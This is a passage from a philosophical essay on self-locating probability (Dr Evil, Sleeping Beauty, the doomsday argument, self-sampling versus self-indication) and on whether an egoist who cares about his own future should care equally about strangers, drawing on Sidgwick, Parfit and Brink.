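Weatherson admits that this is not a strict inconsistency, because a defender can give up countable additivity. Builes is willing to give it up, but points out that a defender can also restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many similar positions.

That restriction solves the problem with Morgan but not the one with Weatherson's Odysseus. Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he lets him go, makes two duplicates and rolls again for the pair. If they also go free, he makes four more and rolls for them, and so on until he rolls a 6. Each Odysseus knows that the roll for his group has a 1/6 chance of landing on 6. But however many Odysseuses there turn out to be, Dr Evil tortures more than half of them (one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on). Every history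 with a chance above zero contains finitely many Odysseuses, so the restricted principle still applies. Its defender has to give up something else, such as the rule that each Odysseus should base his expectation of torture on the known chance of 1/6.

Weatherson also questions whether two minds whose experiences feel the same must have the same evidence. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that one's evidence depends on what one knows. The real Dr Evil may know that he is on the moon, in which case his evidence rules out his being Dup. Builes allows for this by applying his version of the principle only to positions compatible with one's evidence. On Williamson's view, the man on the moon could be right to stay certain and Dup wrong to, even though they reasoned in exactly the same way. But neither could use this difference to find out which man he was.

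### The man who stays certain

Suppose that Dr Evil fully believes the message but remains certain that he is Dr Evil. Builes thinks that reason requires him to give equal credence to being Dr Evil and being Dup. He grants that an unequal division may be consistent, but objects that it is arbitrary. Dr Evil and Dup have the same evidence, and each concludes that the other is in danger. Dr Evil knows that Dup is drawing this conclusion on the same grounds and that Dup is wrong.

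Certainty would also lose O'Leary money. Suppose that each time he wakes, he is offered a bet that wins him 10 if it is 1:00 and loses him 30 if it is 2:00. If he is always certain that it is 1:00, he takes the bet twice and has lost 20 by morning, as he could have predicted when the trunk closed. If Dr Evil and Dup are offered the same bet on being Dr Evil, and both are certain that they are, Dr Evil wins 10 and Dup loses 30. Dr Evil has therefore failed by his own standards, as O'Leary has, only if he cares about his copies.

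If Dr Evil had known about the plan in advance, he might even have chosen to make himself permanently certain, since only Dup would suffer for it. Once he had read the message and begun to doubt, he would have reason to regret that choice. So whether his certainty survives reflection depends on whether he reflects before or after reading the message.

Equal credence can also lead to odd decisions. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as him and facing torture if it surrendered. With the costs given above, one such brain would be enough. Dr Evil would give each of the three positions a credence of 1/3, so refusing to surrender would have an expected cost of about 33, and surrendering about 43. The Force could respond by adding brains of its own, and Dr Evil could then add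 more of his.

There is a more respectable reason to favour some positions over others. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, discuss cosmological theories on which the universe is full of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and last only a moment. Suppose that, on such a theory, most minds with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. If you had to give all these positions equal credence, you could not accept the theory and still think you were probably an ordinary person. A bias against deceived positions would let you do both.

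A bias against thinking oneself deceived can lead a mind to expect a fair coin to favour one side. Suppose somebody wakes in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and then a fair coin decides what happens on Tuesday. If it lands tails, a second person wakes in a green room. If it lands heads, the second person wakes in a white room under green light and is deceived about the walls. A biased mind might start by giving heads and tails equal probability but, within each history, treat a deceived position as a tenth as likely as an undeceived one. On one way of working this out, if that mind learned that it was Monday, its confidence that the untossed coin would land heads would be 20/31, or about 65 per cent. Dogramaci and colleagues can bring this back to 50 per cent by setting aside some prior probability for never having existed. But minds without the bias face similar choices when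 a coin decides how many people there will be, so the problem is not peculiar to Dr Evil.

The remaining charge is that Dr Evil ignores his evidence. He does rely on memories that he knows Dup shares, which is a good reason to call his certainty unreasonable. But proving that he is wrong to be certain requires a further premise, that positions with the same evidence deserve the same credence, and he can reject it without contradicting himself. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that there is never a rationally compelling way to assign credences that are purely about one's own location. On her view, from a practical standpoint, these credences simply encode one's goals. Even without accepting her view, one can conclude that Dr Evil has an unusual prior and has made no provable mistake. Nothing he sees in the next ten minutes can correct him either, because Dup will see it too.

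## Treating oneself as a typical observer

Elga's principle applies only to people whose experiences are exactly alike. Comparing oneself with everybody else requires a stronger rule, which Bostrom (2001) introduces with a thought experiment in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*. A hundred prisoners each occupy one cell in a dungeon. Ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but nobody can see the outside of their own cell. It seems that each prisoner should be 90 per cent confident of being in a blue cell, and if they all bet that they are, ninety of them will win.

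Bostrom generalises this answer as the *self-sampling assumption*: one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's *reference class*. The class is whatever set of observers one treats oneself as drawn from. No actual lottery need have taken place. Suppose that a possible world *w* contains *C*(*w*) members of the class, and that *D*(*w*) of them have exactly the evidence you have. Then

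P(I have this evidence | *w*) = *D*(*w*) / *C*(*w*).

The *strong self-sampling assumption*, which Bostrom adopts in *Observation Selection Theory*, uses the same formula but counts observer-moments instead of observers, as Ruth did when the clock had stopped.

Neither version changes how likely each world was to begin with. The *self-indication assumption* does, because it treats one's own existence as evidence that there are many observers. It multiplies the prior probability of each world by the number of observers there:

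P(*w* | I exist) is proportional to P(*w*) × *C*(*w*).

If you accept both assumptions, *C*(*w*) cancels, and the probability of a world is proportional to P(*w*) × *D*(*w*). Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that the choice of reference class then makes no difference, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence.

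### The doomsday argument

Suppose that you are roughly the 100 billionth human to be born, and that you think it equally likely that there will be 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion. If you are a random draw from all humans who ever live, your chance of having this birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Your rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, so the odds shift from even to 1,000 to 1 in its favour, and you should be 99.9 per cent confident that humanity will end comparatively soon. Even if you had started by giving the smaller total only a 5 per cent chance, you would end up at 98 per cent.

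The shift comes entirely from dividing by the size of the population. A rank of 3 or of 150 billion would have given the same odds as 100 billion, since both histories contain a person at each of these ranks. So it doesn't matter that 100 billion is early in the larger history.

The self-indication assumption cancels this shift. Before you take your rank into account, it makes the larger total a thousand times more likely, because that total includes a thousand times as many people. Your rank then makes the smaller total more likely by the same factor, which returns you to even odds.

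Each assumption also has consequences that are hard to believe. In one of Bostrom's stories, Adam and Eve are the only people, and Adam is tired of hunting. They resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Having the child will lead to billions of descendants. Ordinarily, the chance that such a deer will come is 1 in 10,000. If the deer comes, Adam is one of only two people ever to live, and if it doesn't, he is one of the first two out of billions. If the second case has two billion people, self-sampling makes the odds about 100,000 to 1 that the deer will come.

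The standard objection to self-indication is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. One cosmological theory implies that there are ten trillion intelligent species, another implies that there are ten, and the ordinary evidence is evenly balanced. Reasoning by self-indication, the philosopher concludes that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. No experiment would change his mind, because the chance that the experimenters had cheated or made a mistake is much greater than one in a trillion.

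### Sleeping Beauty

The two assumptions also give different answers in a case with only one person. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and researchers toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the result. If the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. How confident should she be, on waking, that the coin landed heads?

If the reference class is her awakenings, it has one member if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails. Every member fits her evidence, so *D*/*C* is 1 either way, and self-sampling alone leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. Self-indication first doubles the weight of tails, because tails means twice as many awakenings, so her credence in heads becomes 1/3.

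If the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, self-sampling alone raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3, since only half of the awakenings after tails are on a Monday. Adding self-indication makes it rise from 1/3 to 1/2 instead. Neal finds 2/3 ridiculous, because on Monday Beauty is just somebody who has had a good night's sleep and has to guess how a fair coin lands.

He defends 1/3 by imagining a Prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty and takes the same drug, but whom the researchers wake on both days however the coin lands. When the Prince wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because she was only half as likely to be awake with him if the coin landed heads. Beauty has all the information he has, so it would be odd for her to disagree.

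The Prince also causes trouble for self-sampling on its own. If Beauty includes his awakenings in her class, one awakening in three is hers after heads and two in four after tails, which gives heads a credence of 2/5. If she includes everyone's awakenings, her credence approaches 1/3. She can get 1/2, 2/5 or 1/3 from the same rule and evidence, depending on whom she counts.

### Who counts

Beauty can't tell from what she sees on waking whether to count the Prince. The doomsday argument has the same gap. Neal asks whether the class of humans includes extinct species of the genus *Homo*, or gorillas, or descendants with computers implanted in their brains. It would be strange if our chances of settling the galaxy depended on whether apes could learn language. And if we count intellectual communities instead of individuals, the conclusion reverses. There were many in the past and there is one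 now. A civilisation that spread across the galaxy would probably remain one community, whereas a collapse would produce many again.

Widening the class can also remove almost all of the shift. Suppose we knew that a billion billion aliens exist, whatever happens to humanity. If we include them in the class, the odds in favour of the smaller human total drop from 1,000 to 1 to about 1.0002 to 1, because another 200 trillion humans would hardly change the size of the class.

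Bostrom tries to limit the choice of reference class. The narrowest possible class contains only the observer-moments that you could not tell apart from your own. He rejects it because of *freak observers*, such as Boltzmann brains or people whose instruments malfunction. In a large enough universe, somebody makes every possible observation. Every theory of such a universe then implies that someone sees what you see, so with the narrowest class *D*/*C* is 1 on all of them, and your observations could never favour one over another. The widest class produces Adam's deer. Bostrom expects that between these limits "there will remain a subjective factor", as there is in the choice of an ordinary prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas a choice of reference class reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything.

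Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the problem is only apparent. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales, has spent her life in a jail cell and has no idea how large any country is. Being Welsh is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of humanity. If she counts only Wales and the United States and starts with no opinion about their shares, her confidence that Wales is the larger should rise from 1/2 to 3/4. She may be badly wrong, as may anyone who reasons from a sample of one. If she counts the whole world, her evidence bears on a longer chain of fractions, such as the British share of humanity multiplied by the Welsh share of Britain. Each fraction gets the same support as before, as long as the class includes everyone the question is about.

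This works if Alice's prior opinions about the fractions are independent of one another. In the alien example they are dependent, because the number of aliens is fixed and humanity's share of all observers therefore grows with the human total. The choice of class then changes the answer. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that priors in such problems are usually dependent. Their method makes the assumptions easier to see but doesn't remove the need to make them.

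### Beings on Jupiter

A different response is to deny that anyone has been sampled. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) compare a theory on which Jupiter's atmosphere probably contains far more intelligent beings than there are humans on Earth with a theory on which Jupiter has none. They find it absurd to reject the first theory just because humans would be atypical if it were true.

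*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) gives numbers for the example. Suppose biochemistry gives life on Jupiter a probability of 50 per cent, and that if there is life there, a trillion intelligent Jovians are alive today. Hartle and Srednicki give the human population as 6.57 billion. If you treat yourself as a random draw from all intelligent beings in the solar system, you weight the Jovian theory by the human share of the total. Its probability drops to about 0.6 per cent, and you conclude that Jupiter almost certainly has no life without having looked at it.

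Hartle and Srednicki call this the selection fallacy. Our data include the number of humans but nothing about the number of Jovians. The correct likelihood is therefore the probability that a theory gives to the known number of humans, summed over every possible number of Jovians, and it doesn't favour either theory. The human share would belong in the calculation if somebody had picked an intelligent being at random and found that it was human, but noticing that one is human isn't a random selection of this kind. If it were, the two physicists could multiply by the human share twice, since both are human.

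They allow anyone to assume typicality by giving a low prior probability to theories on which we are untypical, as long as the assumption is stated openly. In cosmology, where nobody knows how observers are distributed, they would treat typicality as one hypothesis among others, with a prior that further data and better calculations can revise. They also mention the astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who argued in 1698 that since the Earth is a planet like the others, the others probably have inhabitants too. His assumption that the Earth is a typical planet suggests that Jupiter has inhabitants, whereas assuming that we are typical observers suggests that it has none.

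The replies to Hartle and Srednicki mostly concern large universes. In one of Hartle and Srednicki's models, the universe goes through a great many cycles, and an observer who sees red wants to know whether all the cycles are red or only a few. They accept that the observation can't settle this, because on either theory it is nearly certain that somebody sees red. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) objects that judging theories this way would end experimental science. Even building a second laboratory would be unwise, since each additional one makes it more likely that *some* laboratory gets a misleading result. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, adds that a theory's likelihoods for all the possible observations ought to sum to 1. Hartle and Srednicki's do not, because "somebody sees red" and "somebody sees blue" can both be almost certain.

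Page's requirement is reasonable if the question is what *I* will see, since I will see only one colour. Hartle and Srednicki are asking what somebody will see, and both answers to that question can be true. So the requirement already assumes that the evidence is about one particular observer. The objection about laboratories is harder to dismiss, but it isn't enough to support the doomsday argument. To do physics in a large universe, we have to prefer theories on which most observers with working instruments see what we see, but we don't have to prefer theories with fewer observers.

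*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) proposes to test typicality directly by having readers list their personal data and compare them with the world's population. This can show that a reader is typical of living humans, but it cannot be done for observers on other worlds, such as Jovians, so the article relies on a thought experiment to extend the result to them.

### Someone with exactly these memories

Neal wants to preserve experimental science without relying on either assumption or on a reference class. In his method, *full non-indexical conditioning*, you take account of everything you remember, even the name of your kindergarten teacher. But you use only the uncentred fact that *someone* in the universe has these memories, and ignore the fact that this person is you.

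Let ε be the tiny probability that any given observer has exactly your memories. If *n* observers could have had them, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − ε)^*n*, which is very close to *n*ε as long as *n*ε is small. In Sleeping Beauty this gives 1/3, because two awakenings give two chances for the precise experience Beauty is now having, and one awakening gives only one. For example, a fly may be crawling up the wall when she wakes on Monday and down it when she wakes on Tuesday. In the doomsday case the probabilities do not shift, because only one person has your birth rank. The extra trillions of people in the longer history would all remember being born later, so they add no chance that your memories occur.

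The method can hardly distinguish between theories if the universe is so large that, on every theory, somebody almost certainly has your memories. The problem of freak observers then returns, and Neal recommends leaving such universes out of the thought experiments. He also has to deal with the presumptuous philosopher. He thinks the philosopher is right to prefer a theory on which observers are more densely packed, but he thinks nothing clear follows when the theories differ about the size of the universe.

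Brewer and colleagues find this too presumptuous. Suppose Alice, still in her cell, thinks the probability of life arising on a suitable planet could have almost any order of magnitude. Neal's method would make her 99.9 per cent sure, from her own existence alone, that the probability is above one in a thousand. They avoid this by restoring the self-sampling factor. Alice can then rule out only probabilities so low that there would probably be no observers at all. But this also restores the doomsday argument, which they accept as a mild reason to doubt very large totals.

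### How sampling leads to solipsism

Ruth can apply self-sampling in the waiting room. Suppose she gives even odds that the dog feels anything. If it does, the room contains twelve observer-moments that hour, and if it doesn't, eight. The probability of being at her particular moment is 1/12 in the first case and 1/8 in the second. Her credence that the dog has experiences therefore drops from 50 to 40 per cent without any new evidence about dogs.

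Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, applies this reasoning to solipsism. Suppose you give solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If other people are real, about 109 billion people have been born, so self-sampling gives you at most one chance in 109 billion of being the person you are. If you are the only observer, that chance is 1. By Bayes' theorem, you should then be 99 per cent confident that nobody else exists. Counting observer-moments instead of observers multiplies the effect by another three million, since Lacki takes a moment to last 100 seconds and an average human life over history to last ten years. By this reasoning, you should also doubt your own past and future.

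Here the probability step works against the factual step. A mind that grants that other experiences are as real as its own, and then treats its own as a random draw from all of them, gains a reason to doubt that the others are real. Brewer and colleagues agree that solipsism gives the highest likelihood to the fact of being oneself, but they call this weak evidence. It favours solipsism by a factor of 109 billion, which makes little difference only to someone whose prior probability for solipsism was far below one in 109 billion.

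Lacki argues that solipsism loses its advantage even if we keep self-sampling. A solipsist must be imagining some particular life, and there are at least as many lives to imagine as there are people in the realist's world. If the one-in-a-billion probability is spread over all of them, the version in which you imagine *this* life gets only a minute share. He goes further in his own theory, on which facts about one's location do not directly bear on theories about what the world contains.

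### One moment at a time

Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, reaches a similar view from time-slice rationality. On this account, what you ought to believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times, and beliefs about your own attitudes at other times have no more authority than beliefs about other people's. Builes argues that someone who accepts this should be a *double halfer*, who holds that Beauty should give heads a probability of 1/2 both when she wakes and after she learns that it is Monday.

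His main argument concerns accuracy. Let *h* be Beauty's credence in heads, and measure her inaccuracy by the square of its distance from the truth, which is (1 − *h*)² if the coin landed heads and *h*² if it landed tails. If she wants to minimise her expected *total* inaccuracy over all her awakenings, she counts tails twice and minimises

½(1 − *h*)² + ½(2*h*²),

which gives *h* = 1/3. If she wants to minimise her expected *average* inaccuracy, she minimises ½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*², which gives *h* = 1/2.

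To choose between these aims, Builes changes the story so that the person who wakes on Tuesday is a duplicate of Beauty. If Beauty cares about her own total accuracy, the duplicate's errors don't count, and her answer changes from 1/3 to 1/2. Her answer therefore depends on whether the woman on Tuesday is the same person as the woman on Monday. If a surgeon replaced half of her body on Monday night, and she thought she had an even chance of surviving, she should give heads a probability of 5/12. She could then change her confidence in a coin toss by reading about the metaphysics of personal identity. A person who cares only about how accurate she is now doesn't have this problem, because she averages over the awakenings without knowing which one this is.

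The general form of this view is the *Halfer Rule*, under which you revise your priors using only your evidence about what the world is like, not your evidence about where you are in it. Conitzer (2016), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, argues that it leads to credences nobody could reasonably hold, because they violate the principle that you should not expect your later, better-informed credence to differ from your present one. Suppose researchers wake Beauty on both days, with the usual drug in between, and show her a different fair coin each time. On Sunday she gives the coins a probability of 1/2 of matching. When she wakes and sees heads, under the rule she can infer only that at least one coin landed heads, which leaves three equally likely results, one of them a match. Her credence in a match drops to 1/3, as it would have if she had seen tails, and she knew all this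 on Sunday.

The Halfer Rule is also much closer to Neal's method than their different answers suggest. Both use all the evidence except its indexical part. Builes gets 1/2 because he stipulates that Beauty's awakenings are indistinguishable, while Neal gets 1/3 because he thinks that real awakenings never are. If both are right about what follows from their assumptions, the answer depends on whether her awakenings differ in any detail, even one as minor as a fly.

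### The shared part and the chosen part

Each of these rules multiplies a world's prior probability by a factor. The table lists the factors and their results for the doomsday argument, with all humans as the class, and for Sleeping Beauty, with Beauty's awakenings as the class.

| Rule | Factor for a world *w* | Odds of 200 billion humans against 200 trillion | Beauty's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
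| Self-sampling alone | *D*(*w*) / *C*(*w*) | 1,000 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling with self-indication | *D*(*w*) | 1 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Evidence without its indexical part | chance that anyone in *w* has this evidence | 1 to 1 | 1/2 if her awakenings are exactly alike, about 1/3 if they differ at random |

All the factors are zero for a world in which nobody has your evidence. Every careful reasoner accepts this, and also accepts the more general need to allow for how the evidence came to be available. A telephone poll gives no information about people without telephones, and the existence of life on Earth is little evidence of how common life is, since nobody could have observed a universe without any. Any mind trying to find out what the world is like would be ignoring evidence, in the ordinary sense, if it ignored this.

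The rules differ in how they compare worlds that do contain someone with your evidence, and that evidence can't settle which comparison is right. Whether a larger population counts for a theory, against it or not at all is a choice of prior, and so is whom to count. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, uses algorithmic information theory instead of counting observers to determine what an agent should expect to experience next, and concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are.

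A mind that declines to regard itself as a typical observer therefore contradicts nothing and overlooks no evidence. But if it counts only the moments it cannot tell apart from its own, and the universe is large enough to contain every observation, no experiment will ever help it decide between two theories of that universe.

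## The egoist who cares about his own future

A rule for dividing one's credence doesn't settle whose pain one should try to prevent. The main argument for the value step starts from the fact that nearly everyone already puts up with a little pain now to avoid more later.

Martin is an egoist. This morning he had a tooth filled, which caused him 1 unit of pain and will spare him 3 units next year. On his way out, a nurse asked him to give blood. She told him that the needle would cause him 1 unit of pain and the blood would spare a stranger 3. Martin believed her and refused. In a table like the one for Ruth's waiting room, he would give equal weight to every cell in his own row and none to the other rows. Someone who wants him to take the value step can ask why a pain's row matters so much if its column doesn't.

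### From one's own good to everyone's

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that Martin's prudence and the benevolence he rejects have the same structure. *The Methods of Ethics* (Sidgwick, 1907) starts with prudence. A person's good on the whole is made up of the goods of different moments, as a length is made up of shorter lengths. A moment's date is no reason to give it more or less weight, so "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." People may still prefer a nearer pleasure because it is more certain, or expect more from a week when they will be better able to enjoy it.

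Sidgwick then says that we form the idea of universal good by combining the goods of all sentient beings, just as we formed the idea of one person's good by combining moments. No individual's good is more important than anyone else's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He adds that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at a part of it. He concludes that each of us should regard anyone else's good as much as our own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about. Sidgwick finds this conclusion, the value step, as self-evident as the axiom that if equals are added to equals, the wholes are equal.

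Martin can accept the addition. He agrees that 3 units of pain are more than 1, whoever feels them, but he doesn't see why the total should be his aim. He would have to accept the premise about what a rational being is bound to aim at to reach that conclusion, and he rejects that premise.

Sidgwick also has a weaker principle: the mere fact that A and B are different people cannot make it right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A. Martin can accept this because he is a universal egoist and claims no privilege that he would deny to others. He thinks that the stranger ought to refuse *him* blood if their positions are ever reversed.

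Immanuel Kant tried to get from this kind of consistency to benevolence. He argued that nobody could will a world in which people never helped one another, because everybody sometimes needs help. Sidgwick replies that we can imagine a man so independent that he would endure any hardship rather than accept aid. Sidgwick also rejects John Stuart Mill's argument that if your happiness is good for you and mine is good for me, the happiness of all must be good for all of us. He objects that if each of a thousand people desires their own happiness, it doesn't follow that any of them desires the happiness of the thousand. He thinks only the self-evident principle of benevolence can justify that step.

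### An egoist who watches his words

Sidgwick admits that his argument works only against an egoist who claims, even by implication, that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe. Martin implies this if he says that nature designed him to seek his own happiness, and one can then reply that a stranger's equal happiness must be just as good from that point of view. But if Martin says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, Sidgwick sees no way to argue him out of it.

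Sidgwick even thinks that common sense supports the careful egoist. He shares the ordinary view that the difference between one person and another is "real and fundamental". Each of us is therefore concerned with the quality of our own existence in a way that we are not concerned with anyone else's. He doesn't see how to prove that this difference should not decide what a person ultimately aims at.

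One could appeal to Martin's interests instead. The law and public opinion often give people self-interested reasons to be considerate, and Sidgwick thinks that most people would be happier if they had wider sympathies, since selfish people soon get bored. But he denies that sympathy always makes duty and self-interest coincide. Most people feel far more for a spouse or child than for mankind, so stronger sympathies may give them another reason to put their families first. Relieving other people's misery can also make a person unhappy. If Martin gave blood because it would make him happier, he would still be an egoist.

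Sidgwick accepted both principles. He thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end, but also that one ought to promote the happiness of all. These fit together only if doing one's duty always serves one's own happiness in the end. A just God could ensure this, but Sidgwick could not find in his moral consciousness any certainty that such a God exists. Without some guarantee, he saw "an ultimate and fundamental contradiction" in our intuitions about reasonable conduct. When duty and self-interest clashed, people would have to act on non-rational impulses. Philosophers call this problem the *dualism of practical reason*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004), he and his wife Eleanor hoped that their research into the paranormal might show that people survive death, which they considered a vital support for morality, but the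 results were less conclusive than they had wished.

Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, finds Sidgwick torn between two accounts of this conflict. On the first, egoism and utilitarianism are rival theories of morality. On the second, which Brink takes to be Sidgwick's considered view, utilitarianism is the correct theory of morality and egoism is the correct theory of what is rational for an individual. On that view, Martin would have acted wrongly but not irrationally in refusing the nurse. On either account, the contradiction that troubled Sidgwick arises only in a mind that accepts both principles, and Martin accepts only egoism.

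Derek Parfit later proposed a compromise in *Conflicting reasons* (2016), where he holds that impartial and self-interested reasons can be compared, though only imprecisely. In his view, impartial reasons are often decisive, but in many other cases a person's own interests are reason enough to choose the outcome that is worse overall. If so, people may give their own pain some extra weight, up to a limit that nobody can state exactly. This rules out Martin's complete indifference to strangers, but it doesn't go as far as the value step.

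### Why one feeling should care about another

Sidgwick could not refute the egoist, but he did challenge him. If Martin may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, another person may ask why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. Sidgwick thought that David Hume's followers could not dismiss this second question as silly, as most people would, because they hold that the self is only a series of feelings and that the permanent "I" is a fiction. Why, then, should one part of the series care about another part any more than about some other series? This morning's feelings in the dentist's chair are distinct from next year's toothache, just as they are from a stranger's pain.

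Sidgwick didn't pursue the question, since he accepted the ordinary view of the self. Parfit (1984) observes in *Reasons and Persons* that the egoist's challenge to benevolence and Hume's challenge to egoism cannot both succeed if they rest on views about personal identity. The egoist relies on a deep distinction between persons, which requires a deep unity within each life, and Hume denies that unity.

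Hume's view may not force Martin to change his mind, either. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that the experiences in a life still form a series, held together by their continuity and connectedness. An egoist could claim that reason requires him to make that series as good as possible. This answers Sidgwick's question by making concern for one's own series a basic principle. Martin could offer no further argument for this principle, but Sidgwick had none for benevolence. Only more radical views, on which a subject lasts for a single moment or there is only one subject, would leave Martin without a series of his own to care about.

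### "I" and "now"

Parfit finds a better argument in Sidgwick's question, one that does not depend on what a person is. "I" refers to a particular person just as "now" refers to a particular time, and someone deciding what to do is asking "What shall I do *now*?" Nobody needs to add "here", because a person who is here now cannot also be somewhere else. Egoists give special status to the person acting but not to the time of acting. Parfit calls his objection to this the *appeal to full relativity*. The modest version is that if a reason can be a reason for only one person, it can also be a reason for that person at only one time. The bolder version is that we should reject any theory on which reasons are relative to persons but neutral between times.

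Parfit shows how this leaves the egoist open to objections from two opponents. The utilitarian Hastings Rashdall asked how it could be reasonable to take the point of view of the part once one knows that the whole exists. Martin can reply that he is not the whole, so he may act from *his* point of view. But someone who thinks that only present aims count can then say that Martin has to decide from his point of view *now*. If Martin answers that a pain is no less real for being a year away, Rashdall can reply that a pain is no less real for being somebody else's.

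The opponent who relies on present aims can care about more than how he feels at this moment. Parfit calls the narrower view absurd, and suggests that its absurdity may have kept Sidgwick from seeing the force of the argument. Parfit's own alternative is the *present-aim theory*. In the version he favours, I have most reason now to do whatever would best fulfil those of my present desires that are not irrational. Such desires can be about next year, or about other people.

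| | Have the filling (1 now, to spare himself 3 next year) | Give blood (1 now, to spare a stranger 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial benevolence | yes | yes |
| Egoism about one's whole life | yes | no |
| Egoism about the present moment | no | no |
| Present-aim theory | depends on what he now wants | depends on what he now wants |

On the present-aim theory, a man who neglects his teeth and gives blood every month might be making no mistake at all.

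The argument comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

- Persons and times deserve the same treatment.
- One ought to weigh all the times in one's own life equally.
- One may give one's own pain more weight than an equal pain in someone else.

If Martin cares about other people as he cares about his own future, he must give blood, and if he cares about his future as little as he cares about other people, he may neglect his teeth. He can keep both attitudes only by denying that persons and times deserve the same treatment. Knowing that the claims conflict doesn't help him decide which one to drop. The same conflict would arise for someone with the opposite attitudes, who cared equally about everyone's pain today and not at all about anyone's pain tomorrow.

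*Parfit's P* quotes Parfit's verdict that we should reject the self-interest theory and accept the critical version of the present-aim theory. He thinks it is not irrational to care more about oneself, but that caring about a friend or a cause may be no less rational. An egoist like Martin can therefore accept Parfit's whole view without becoming impartial. He would have to give up the claim that everyone must be prudent, but he could still rationally ignore the stranger.

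Parfit admits that the analogy between "I" and "now" is only formal, since times do not resemble people. He supports it by comparing two wishes. A man doing a ghastly job may know that somebody had to do it and wish that it weren't him. He may also know that he had to do it sooner or later and wish that he weren't doing it now. Both wishes seem natural, and Parfit thinks both can be defended on similar grounds. I am more directly related to my own feelings than to yours, and I am now more directly related to what I feel now than to what I will feel next year.

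He also argues that some egoists do not treat all times alike. Suppose a man's two strongest desires for fifty years are that Venice be saved and that he help save it, and he pays regularly into a fund for the city. Then he loses interest. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, his old desires may outweigh all his present and future ones, because he has only a few years left. An egoist who equates a person's good with the fulfilment of all their desires would then have to call it irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to contribute and never will again. If the egoist replies that past desires don't count because they are past, he admits that time can matter. Martin avoids this difficulty because he counts pains, and nothing he does now can change a pain he has already had.

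### Who gets paid back

Martin's best defence is to explain why persons and times should be treated differently. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, does this by appealing to compensation. When Martin suffers in the dentist's chair to avoid a toothache, he also gets the benefit, so he is compensated automatically. When he gives blood, the stranger benefits, and Martin is compensated only if the stranger does something for him in return. Brink connects this with John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Rawls thought that utilitarians balance gains and losses across a whole society in a way that is suitable only for one person.

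But Martin this morning may not be compensated at all, because he had the pain and only Martin next year will enjoy the benefit. Parfit had made a similar point in *Comments* (1986), arguing that on his view of personal identity, compensation between different moments of a life is as problematic as compensation between different people.

Brink replies that once we divide a person into parts, we have no reason to stop before we reach momentary slices, and a slice doesn't last long enough to act or to benefit from an earlier action. Longer segments, such as Martin's forties, overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and we can't say which one should be compensated. They also have to share a body and cooperate on long projects. Brink compares them to the strands of a rope, which we can pick out, although the rope is what stands out. He concludes that the agent is the whole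 person.

Most of that person is absent when he makes a decision, since part of his life is over and part has yet to happen. Brink answers that a nation can go to war without its whole population making the decision, because some people act on behalf of the rest. Martin's present self can act for the whole Martin in the same way. This describes prudent people well, but someone can understand whom he is supposed to represent and still not act for them, as when a finance minister steals from the treasury or a man spends his pension at forty.

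Brink is answering someone who thinks that only the agent's own present interest counts, and he can fairly object that a momentary slice of a person can hardly have interests worth pursuing. But his defence is less effective against Parfit's present-aim theorist, who can agree that the agent is a whole person who lives for eighty years and denies only that this person must always put his own lifetime welfare first. If he gives blood because he wants the stranger to be spared, he gets what he wants, and compensation is irrelevant.

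Another of Parfit's arguments against equal concern for all times does depend on what persons are. The psychological connections between Martin now and Martin later, such as memories and intentions, usually weaken over the years, and Parfit thinks Martin's concern may rationally weaken with them. If Martin cares half as much about himself next year as about himself today, the toothache counts as 1.5 units and he should still have the filling. If the toothache were thirty years away and he cared a quarter as much about himself then, it would count as 0.75, and he could rationally skip the dentist.

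Brink objects that an addict would then have less reason to quit the more quitting would change him, although self-improvement is a standard example of prudence. He adds that personal identity depends on an unbroken chain of connections, and a chain can be unbroken even if its ends have little to do with each other, so every stage is equally part of the one life. Parfit had anticipated that last point. All my relatives are equally my relatives, he says, but my cousin has a weaker claim to my estate than my children do. Brink answers with the case of an asset that belongs to the whole family, which it would be right to share equally. They disagree about whether Martin's present self owns the morning or only manages it on behalf of the rest of his life.

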